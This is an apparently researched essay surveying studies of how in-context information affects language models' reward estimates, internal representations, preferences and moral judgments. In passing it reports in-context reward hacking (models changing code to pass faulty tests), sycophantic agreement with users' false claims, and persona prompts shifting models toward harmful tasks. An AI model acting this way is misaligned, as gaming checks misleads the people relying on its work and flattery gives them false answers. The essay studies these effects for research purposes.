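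These models only estimate reward. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) extended the proof to two methods that also improve behaviour, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA estimates the expected reward of each action in each state, and actor-critic also adjusts a second set of numbers that set each action's probability. One linear attention layer takes a stretch of experience as input and outputs the updated numbers. Ordinary code outside the transformer then uses them to choose actions and collect more experience.

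Liang and Lai trained such layers to copy the standard updates on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, the transformer's performance rose quickly from near-random, approached that of the best possible policy, and closely tracked the standard algorithm's. They also proved that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them. A single head of ordinary softmax attention performed worse than the standard algorithm.

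If we reverse the sign of every reward in the prompt, the same frozen weights will steer the agent towards the outcomes it used to avoid. Its goal need not have changed, just as a taxi driver can go to the opposite end of town for a different passenger without any change in why they drive. The layer still turns whatever is in the reward row into updated numbers, and the code outside it acts on them in the same way as before. If this system has a value at all, it is a high total in the reward row, which no prompt changes.

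### Expected reward inside language models

Those transformers were trained for reinforcement learning, and their designers marked which entry was the reward. Ordinary language models learn from text, but surprisingly, something similar appears in them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first choice, left or right, led to one of two states and gave no reward. The second gave a reward that depended on both choices. Each of the 100 runs lasted 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven. The 70B model often found the best policy, while the 8B version stayed near chance.

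Demircan and colleagues fitted several models of learning to these choices. The best fit was Q-learning, which uses temporal-difference errors to estimate the future reward of each action. It fit better than a version based only on immediate reward. A model that just repeated frequent past actions did worse than chance.

They then looked for the error signal inside Llama using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which are often easier to interpret than single activations. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Switching off the feature least related to the error didn't have that effect on the fit, so the signal helps to produce the behaviour.

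Another of their tasks separates expectation from desire even better. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted the next one. There was no reward, yet features again tracked temporal-difference errors, this time about which points would come up later. Switching off the feature that best matched these errors lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Since each point leads to about four others, 24.3% is close to the highest accuracy possible. Llama uses this kind of signal to learn sequences whether or not they involve reward.

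The learning can still be biased. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues found that language models learn more from outcomes that are better than expected than from worse ones. The bias reversed for feedback about options the model hadn't chosen, and it disappeared when the task implied no agency. If an option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the step size is 0.2 after better-than-expected outcomes and 0.1 after worse ones, the estimate settles around 0.67 instead of 0.5. An agent that learns this way will stick with its choices for too long, but the error is in how much reward it expects.

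In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to read a model's activations and predict whether the model's answer to a problem would be correct. They then removed the inputs that this network relied on least. Its predictions were almost as accurate with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining entries of the activation vector "value neurons", a name that makes it easy to confuse expected reward with values.

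In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing the top 1% of these entries in a single layer cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing random entries left accuracy at 74.6%. In one layer, zeroing the top entries barely changed recall of facts but lowered accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems by 16 to 40 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues defined reward as correctness, and no reward appears in the context. The entries carry something like the model's confidence. When the researchers used them to predict success before the model had begun to answer, the average score was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and question length alone scored 0.62. They call the evidence from zeroing the entries preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may overlap with entries that are unusually large and matter for other reasons. A student can expect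 to fail an exam without caring about it. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether these entries predict choices between options, as a preference vector does.

### Two opposed results on scored attempts

Finding an internal estimate of reward doesn't show how much a score in the prompt affects what a language model does. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reward Is Enough* by having a model attempt a task, receive a numerical reward, and try again with all its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. In one version, the model is told alternately to give a completely different answer and to try for a higher reward.

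In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With rewards in its context, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once in 50 attempts per problem. It solved 49% with independent attempts, and 47% and 44% with two methods in which it criticises its own work in words. The model did worse when Song and colleagues set all rewards to zero. It also did much worse when it saw no rewards and only had to keep giving different answers, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

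Their most convincing test used 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ends. The model saw only a title and had to write the abstract, and its reward was the share of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. The loop reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44 and the self-criticism methods reached 0.45 and 0.46. This measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may account for part of the gain. None of the comparisons ran the same loop with scrambled rewards.

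Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did scramble the rewards in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their abstract mentions four benchmarks and six models, but they report results on only three benchmarks, two of programming problems and ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. The learning curves come from Qwen-3.5-9B, with a check on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards, which gave the worst attempt the best score.

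All four versions scored higher than attempts without any memory, and their curves nearly coincided. On one programming benchmark, scores were 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.098, so a modest benefit is still possible. With flipped rewards, programming scores were slightly lower but still well above the no-memory level.

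A second test gave all six models prompts containing the same five attempts and varied only the rewards. Of 360 pairs of a model and a programming problem, 147 improved on the no-memory baseline, but true rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of these. This is weaker evidence of insensitivity to reward than it seems, because ties were counted as insensitivity and there were probably many of them. If ties were rare and the rewards made no difference, true rewards should have come first by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases.

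The model's copying is stronger evidence. Without any memory, 16.3% of Qwen's programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it the attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%. Seeing the worst attempt made each of its tokens about 52% more probable on average. Adding or flipping rewards changed this by no more than about 6%, though always in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list, with its reward unchanged, raised the rate at which Qwen reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

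### What could reconcile them

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B for the curves, five others in the fixed-memory test |
| Attempts in the prompt | As many as fit | Ten drawn at random in programming, all in ScienceWorld |
| Rewards shown | For single steps in two tasks, for whole answers in others | For whole attempts |
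| Instruction | Explore, or earn a higher reward | In programming, solve the task again; in ScienceWorld, imitate high-reward behaviour |
| Main measure | Often the best result so far | The current result |
| Tests of the reward | Set to zero, or removed along with the instruction to use it | Flipped, random or removed |

Model size probably matters. In Demircan and colleagues' game, Llama's 8B version also failed to learn from reward, while the 70B version succeeded. Qwen-3.5-9B hardly responded to an explicit instruction not to repeat its failures either, and a model that ignores a plain instruction will hardly respond to a number. In ScienceWorld runs that used the words "failure" and "success" instead of numbers, flipping the words did lower performance, which supports this. Kwon and colleagues note that they tested no model above 100 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation,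 though, because GPT-5-mini did no better than the other five models in the fixed-memory test.

I think the more important difference is how much the reward adds to what the model can already work out. A model that reads ten attempts at a familiar programming problem can often tell which parts are useful without the reward, and even corrupted attempts helped Qwen about as much as intact ones. In the test with unseen abstracts, the score was almost the only source of new information. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) describes a purer case of learning from reward. Its models learned to classify texts from rewards for their own guesses, even when the labels were abstract and gave no hint of which texts they belonged to, which left little besides the reward to learn from. However, the process was unstable until the researchers modified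 it, and the models reasoned poorly about their errors.

Song and colleagues also found that 597 of 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward label, when chance would produce about 102. This fits either result, since Kwon and colleagues agree that models detect the reward but dispute how much it changes their behavior. Repeating the test on unseen abstracts with flipped scores would help settle the dispute. A model that follows the score should then recover less and less of the true wording.

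### Scores as information and scores as goals

Even if Song and colleagues are entirely right, their models may not value reward. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 scored each step by judging whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, giving 3 if this was certain and 0 if it was impossible. A model trying to solve the puzzle should avoid a step scored 0 whether or not it values points. The instructions also asked for higher rewards. Song and colleagues tried leaving the instructions out, but the best results all came from runs that asked the model to earn more reward.

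Separating the two roles requires a score that conflicts with the task. *COBALT* (2026) did this by giving programming models feedback from faulty test cases, so that correct programs appeared to fail. Even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy the faulty tests. This behavior, known as in-context reward hacking, is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a model that pursues a score even when this defeats the score's purpose. But a model that trusts the tests more than its own reasoning would do the same. Telling the model which tests are faulty would separate these explanations, because misplaced trust in the tests should then disappear.

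Kwon and colleagues' flipped rewards create a similar conflict, since a model that pursued the score would have to write failing programs. Qwen mostly didn't write them. It also didn't treat the scores as accurate, or the flipped ones would have misled it. Its behaviour changed because it copied what was in its context, which requires neither a new expectation of reward nor a new goal.

A purchasing agent could likewise go on placing the orders that used to earn points after its manager announces that points no longer count. To tell a new value from mere repetition of a long log, researchers would have to show high-scoring and low-scoring orders equally often and in the same positions, then check that the agent still favors only the high-scoring ones once points stop counting. They would also have to check that the agent isn't still treating the old points as a sign of what the manager likes.

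## What changes inside a model: representations of facts and of preferences

The orders an agent places may not show whether it wants something new or still believes something about its manager. Researchers can look for further evidence in its activations by reading its representations of facts separately from its representations of the options it chooses between.

### Reading activations and changing them

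A linear probe predicts some property from a model's activations $h$:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit examples with known answers, then test the formula on new examples. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation extends in that direction. Even if the formula predicts the answers well, the model may not use the information.

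To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the model's activations and see how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + c\,d$. The direction can come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, which is how Bigelow and colleagues made their persona vectors. Erasure removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, and patching copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another.

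These tests can give different answers. Suppose three entries in a model's activations are all 2 when it prefers option A and all −2 when it prefers option B. Later layers add up the first two entries, choose A if the sum is positive, and ignore the third. When the model prefers A:

| Intervention | Entries | Sum of the first two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 2) | 4 | A |
| Steer the first entry by −5 | (−3, 2, 2) | −1 | B |
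| Erase the first entry | (0, 2, 2) | 2 | A |
| Steer the third entry by −5 | (2, 2, −3) | 4 | A |

A probe could read the preference perfectly from any of the three entries, including the one that has no effect. Steering the first entry changes the choice, but erasing it doesn't, because the second still carries the same information. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control a choice, though the model may not need that direction to choose. Steering can also produce activations that no ordinary text would. In this example, it can make the entries disagree, which they never do otherwise.

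### A map made of familiar words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), studied how a model's representation of a small world forms as it reads. They placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk across it, writing down each word they reached. Llama-3.1-8B saw only this list and had to predict a word next to the current one on the grid.

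The researchers averaged the model's activations over each word's recent occurrences, then plotted the sixteen averages along the two directions in which they differed most. After 1,400 words of context, the plot looked like the grid. When the researchers used a ring of ten words instead, the averages formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a later one, matching their positions in the ring.

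They measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose "apple", "bird" and "milk" stand in a row and each activation is a single number. The values 1, 2 and 3 give an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, counting each link once, while 1, 3 and 2 give 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues suggested that the model carries out an implicit optimization, as in the gradient descent constructions, with this energy as the quantity it reduces.

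But the energy can fall without any such procedure. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, an article on ICLR Blogposts, offers a simpler explanation based on two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation of the next. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text, and predict that it will follow again. Since every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, repeating an earlier step is always correct. Switching off 32 induction heads cut Llama's accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off 32 previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

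The map may be a by-product of this copying. Adding the average of its neighbours' values to each word's value changes the earlier, badly ordered values 1, 3 and 2 to 4, 4.5 and 5. The values now follow the order of the row, and the energy has dropped from 5 to 0.5, although the procedure includes no search for a low energy. The ICLR Blogposts article reports the same effect with sixteen random vectors, which formed a clear grid after one round of mixing. In Llama, switching off the previous-token heads broke up the grid. Switching off the induction heads left the grid in place but accuracy collapsed, so the model still had a map but could hardly use it. The article does not explain why the grid appears only after a long context, even though the previous-token heads work from the start.

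In reply, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argued that copying alone is not a sufficient explanation. They mixed walks over a grid of sixteen words with walks over a ring of the same words. When each supplied half the context, both layouts appeared in Llama's activations, along perpendicular directions. They would have expected simple copying to produce a single blend. They also patched activations from a grid context into a ring context. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that the ring context had never shown side by side.

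This patching result is limited evidence that the model represents the overall layout, because near the last layer the final activation largely contains the model's prediction. Patching would carry that prediction over even if the model had copied those neighbours from the grid context. Steering is a better test because it used a single direction computed from other contexts. It produced 45% of the full difference between grid and ring predictions, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels did almost nothing. Steering worked much less well for particular links that the context had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall layout operate together, which fits this mixed evidence.

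A model can learn a new arrangement of concepts without losing the old one. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual order still dominated the activations, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth most important directions. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled ring. This is mildly reassuring about an agent whose goal is stated in old terms, since the agent may still represent those terms after learning new ones.

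### Inert and deployable representations

A map in the activations is of little use if the rest of the computation can't use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if researchers can decode it but it has no such effect. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, all of which formed maps like those in Llama.

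Their first test changed only where the random walk appeared. When it was at the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between the last word and the prediction, they often failed. The maps were equally good in both cases. The copying account explains the failures well, because induction heads look for earlier occurrences of the current token, which was now a formatting token.

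In the second test, the models saw examples of a rule after the walk, such as pairs in which the second word lies two steps below the first, and had to apply the rule to another word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. Guessing a random neighbour would give 33% on the one-step rule.

Elimination does equally well on the two-step rule. The grid has eight such pairs, which use every word once. Six pairs served as examples and the question was a word from a seventh, so only three unused words remained as possible answers. The models may therefore have barely used the map.

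The models could mostly follow the rule itself. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right on the same grid. The map also seemed to fade from the walk to the examples, where words had a higher Dirichlet energy. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words were arranged in a line but failed on grids. Both Gemini models got essentially everything right when given the coordinates. Stronger models have been released since, and they may not have these failures.

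A model can make better use of the same map when its prompt includes demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own random walk, examples and answer. The demonstrations used different placements of words, so they gave no information about the question's map. Accuracy still rose in all nine models they tested.

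The map was no more accurate than before, but the model encoded it differently. Probes fitted with demonstrations in the prompt could not read the map when the demonstrations were absent. Erasing the map's directions also hurt predictions more than before, relative to erasing the same number of unrelated directions. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the map more, though still only partly, and they say shortcuts such as elimination also contribute to the gain.

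In the earlier example, an agent that funds research on a disease reads that it is really two unrelated diseases. If this new picture is inert, the agent will keep choosing grants as before. Its goal will seem to have survived a change in its world model, but the change never affected the computation that chooses grants. Unchanged choices are therefore evidence of stable values only if the new facts affect something else that the agent does. The risk of this mistake is probably greatest when a model has to work out structure from many scattered observations, since the models used the layout of the grid much better when the prompt stated it.

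### A truth direction that changes with the role

Probes for facts have another weakness, which matters even more for probes of preferences. A direction that separates true from false statements in one context may not do so in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a direction in Gemma-3-27B by giving it yes/no questions with right and wrong answers. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the wrong answers scored as more "factual" than the right ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

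The direction may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new one that had to separate true from false answers both normally and on opposite day. They tested it on conversations written by someone else, including Gemma's replies. In one, the model comes to say that it is conscious, and in another it claims spiritual powers. Scores along this direction hardly changed for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

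Two further results suggest that this was mostly role-play, although it looks like a change of belief confined to one topic. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one defending and one denying their consciousness, the scores switched depending on whose turn it was, whereas a person's beliefs would not change every turn. The scores also changed much less when the model had only written a science fiction story about a conscious language model.

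The results come from a small number of conversations, and the researchers read the scores only after supplying an answer, so they couldn't directly test whether this direction caused the model's answers. Still, the results show that a probe fitted in one context needs to be checked again in another. A changed score may mean that the model now represents different claims as true, or that the direction now represents something else.

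### The preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues applied these methods to preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to do from pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, requests from real chats and harmful requests. They used these choices to fit a utility for each task. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything. The probe's weights are the preference vector.

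On tasks outside the fitting set, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Even when the fitting set contained no tasks on the same topic, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe might still succeed just by recognising the kind of task, for example by detecting maths when the model usually prefers maths. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into vectors. This probe predicted the utilities less well.

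A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes the context. Adding sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt made the models more or less likely to choose tasks about cheese. Changes in the probe's scores for the affected tasks correlated with these changes in choice at about 0.95. Another test changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that subject had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

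They also gave Gemma a persona prompt describing a cruel character who enjoys causing harm. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied answers that carried out the requests. Then they compared the scores at the end of those answers:

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
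| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector's ranking reversed but the text encoder's did not, so a general description of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the reversal. However, the encoder's difference also shrank by about two thirds, which suggests that such a description can explain part of the shift. The reversal occurred only in this setting. In Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the user's message, the preference vector's difference moved towards zero without changing sign.

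Steering with the vector can also control Gemma's choices. For each pair of tasks, the researchers added a multiple of the vector to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the activations' typical size, the probability of choosing the task with the added vector rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

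But erasing the vector made almost no difference. Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, and erasing a random direction changed more choices. As in the example with three entries, other directions probably carry enough of the same information for the model to choose without this one. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one. In Qwen, where the probe predicted best, steering hardly worked, though they tried it on only ten pairs.

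In Gemma at least, the reading changed with the context even though the weights, the direction and the task stayed the same. The argument about readouts allowed for this, and here it happened in a readout that can control what the model chooses, which is good evidence that a context can affect evaluative computation. A change in beliefs about the tasks is an unlikely explanation, because "you adore cheese" contains no information about cheese or the consequences of writing about it.

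However, the prompts in these experiments either stated the preference directly or described a character who would have it. The experiments therefore show that a context can change a model's evaluations when it specifies what to prefer. They did not test whether new information about the world could also change those evaluations.

### Preference or compliance

A sceptic could say that the vector measures how well a task fits the prompt, and that the model has no preference beyond following instructions. Harmful tasks fit the instructions under the evil persona, so they would also get high scores if the sceptic were right.

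Gilg and colleagues reply that steering could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. If the vector increased obedience to the persona prompt, they argue, adding it to a harmless task should have pushed the model towards the harmful one. This rules out a general obedience signal, but the vector might instead mark a particular task as the one the instructions call for. Adding it to the harmless task would then make the model choose that task, as observed.

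Their other arguments are better. Some prompts set one preference against another, for instance by describing a character who loves cheese but finds maths tedious, then presenting a maths problem about cheese. Such a prompt doesn't determine how to weigh the two preferences, but the probe's scores still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. They also fitted a probe to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B assistant and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters, and which therefore had no persona prompt to obey. For all eleven, the probe predicted preferences better than assuming they matched the assistant's.

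Fine-tuning doesn't always preserve the preference direction. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave like a sadist, the probe fitted to the assistant correlated at −0.10 with the new preferences, while a probe fitted to the sadist reached 0.71. So although a prompt can change the reading of an existing preference direction, training may create a preference that the old direction doesn't capture.

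The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, and in Gemma this separation reversed when the prompt described a compulsive liar, much as the truth and ethics directions reversed on opposite day. A vector that measured what suits the character the model is currently playing would behave this way, whereas one that tracked only how much the model likes a task would not obviously do so.

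This reading fits the evidence better than plain compliance. It also covers the conflicting prompts, because a character can have preferences that nobody has spelled out. But it leaves open whether the model has taken on the character's goal or only represents it to play the part. For the model to count as having taken on the goal, the goal would have to keep guiding its choices in tasks where nobody had asked for the character. When Gilg and colleagues moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, steering worked almost as well, but the model was still meant to play the same character.

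### The experiment that is missing

The graph experiments changed a model's representation of a small world in which nothing was better or worse than anything else. The preference experiments changed what a model favoured without teaching it anything about the world. Combining them would test whether new facts can change a model's evaluations.

Researchers could study the agent that funds medical research. They would first fit a preference vector to its choices between many grants and check that steering along the vector changes those choices. They would then give the agent a long set of clinical reports from which it could infer that what it had treated as one disease is actually two. The reports should contain no instructions, no character to play and no opinions about which patients matter. A second set, equally long and similar in style, would give the agent no reason to change its view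 of the disease.

Before looking at preferences, researchers would have to show that the agent can use its new representation of the facts in an unrelated task, such as predicting which drug will help a patient, and that erasing the representation makes those predictions worse. If the agent fails this check, unchanged scores on the preference vector are not evidence about its values.

Suppose it passes, and the score of a grant for one of the two diseases falls. The agent may expect the grant to help fewer people, so researchers should state in both conditions how many patients each grant would cure and how sick those patients are. They should also ask about grants for other diseases, because stating the facts about this one could hide a shift in the goal that the model infers.

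A remaining difference might still come from a change in what the vector measures. To check this, researchers would need to fit a second probe to choices made after the reports and compare its scores with the first probe's. If the two probes agree and steering along the original direction still works, researchers could tell the agent that the reports were forged and see whether its evaluation stays changed once it no longer believes them.

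## Experiments that add facts or arguments and measure moral and political judgments

Researchers can test whether new information changes what a model favours by giving it facts or arguments and comparing its moral or political judgments before and after. They don't need access to the model's activations to do this. These experiments address our question most directly, but most of them present the information together with someone's opinion.

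### The same question before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again with everything it had read or written still in its context.

In two of the four activities, another model tried to change the first model's answers. One was a debate in which the two models took opposite sides. In the other, a persuasion task, the second model had ten rounds and could use only one technique, such as presenting facts or citing admired people. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer. Language models wrote the dilemmas from 39 principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. In one dilemma, street artists want to stage a loud performance about surveillance but lack two permits, and the neighbours have complained about earlier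 noise.

In the other two activities, the model either read up to 80,000 words of a political text or researched the text on the web. Half of the 14 texts leaned conservative, such as Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and half leaned progressive, such as Marx's *Capital*. The model then gave its position on 51 policies, including gun control, rent control and abortion.

Geng and colleagues measured stated positions by making the model choose between supporting and opposing a statement. To measure actions, they had it make a decision in a role or complete a task with software tools, and GPT-5-mini judged which position the action implied. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions:

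| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
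| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

In all six models, research changed fewer stated positions than reading did, perhaps because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. During persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed most of their stated positions in the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

Some of these answers would have changed even without new context. If a model answers yes to a dilemma 70% of the time, two separate answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, even if nothing happens in between. Geng and colleagues chose debate questions on which two models had disagreed, which probably made such borderline cases more common. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this noise on 2,939 personal conflicts from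 a Reddit forum. When each of four models judged the same conflict repeatedly, its judgments were inconsistent in 4% to 13% of cases. Geng and colleagues' main results do not include a comparable test in which the questions are repeated without new context.

Noise can't explain all of the changes, though. After a debate, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points from its first position on a scale from 0 to 100. Grok changed 51% of its positions after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and only 14% after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Geng adds in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that the changes generally followed the slant of the text.

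The evidence is weaker for progressive texts and for actions. After reading *Capital*, Grok changed 27.5% of its choices between support and oppose, but its average answer on the 0-to-100 scale hardly moved. Either many of the changed choices were noise, or the remaining answers moved further in the direction they already leaned. Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of its actions after each text, and nearly as many after research. These similar rates look more like the result of an unstable measure than of a book's influence.

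### What else could have changed

Geng and colleagues treat both stated positions and actions as signs of belief, and note that neither has to match what a model represents internally. We would classify most of their questions as measuring possible changes in beliefs about the world, beliefs about what somebody wants, or instrumental preferences, rather than in the evaluative computation itself.

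Whether to answer a risky request depends largely on whether it is harmful. One request was for a guide to giving officials gifts under an imaginary law that allows them. A model that agrees to help and later refuses may have concluded that the user wants advice on bribery, which is a belief about the user's aims. Claude often refused such requests, which made it more likely, according to Geng and colleagues, to convince the other model that they were harmful. Half of the debate questions were of this kind, so GPT-5's 54.7% may include many changes that have little to do with values.

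About 40 of the 51 policies are mainly means to something else. Someone who cares about tenants might stop supporting rent control after reading that it reduces the supply of housing. Views on same-sex marriage and reparations for slavery depend more on a person's values, but even views on the death penalty depend partly on whether people think it deters murder. Overall percentages for each book don't separate these cases.

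Changed answers to the moral dilemmas are better candidates for a change of values, because the dilemmas describe the facts and leave the model to weigh the interests. But an opponent can add facts while arguing, or show that a position follows from a value the model already has. One persuasion technique did the latter and changed 60.8% of GPT-5's stated positions, compared with 64.4% for citing admired people and 72.7% for presenting facts. If GPT-5 had responded mainly to evidence, presenting facts should have had a much larger advantage over citing admired people. The techniques may have worked largely because, in all of them, an opponent kept pressing for ten rounds.

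Actions are no easier to interpret. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant who is missing documents. The judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, but a clerk with no opinion on immigration would also deny the application if the rules required documents. A model that switches from approval to denial may have changed only its view of what the job involves.

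### Agreement with the speaker

Models may simply have been agreeing with the other speaker in all of the debate and persuasion experiments. Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with a user's views sycophancy, and often attribute it to training that rewards answers people like. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether approval-seeking is the cause. The study took factual questions that four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer.

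The models followed the false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. In one condition, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see the answer and that only correctness counted. This made little difference to how often the models adopted the user's mistake, although separate checks showed that they could identify the audience. So at least for facts, much of what looks like flattery seems to be a general tendency to treat text in the context as evidence and to give unsupported claims too much weight.

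A less agreeable model therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but Opus also accepted far fewer suggestions from credible sources (27% compared with 98%). For half of the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion pointed to the right answer. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights only for their role in sycophancy. Setting those weights to zero also made the models less willing to accept good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same effect from interventions that simply suppress agreement. If an experimenter makes a model resist its opponent in a debate, the model may also ignore the facts the experiment was supposed to teach it.

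These results concern facts. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that agreement on moral or social matters uses the same mechanism. The best evidence on moral questions comes from experiments that change who speaks first. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts. When both models gave their verdicts at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of conflicts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude changed its first verdict in 28% of conflicts with GPT-4.1, and Gemini did so in 41%.

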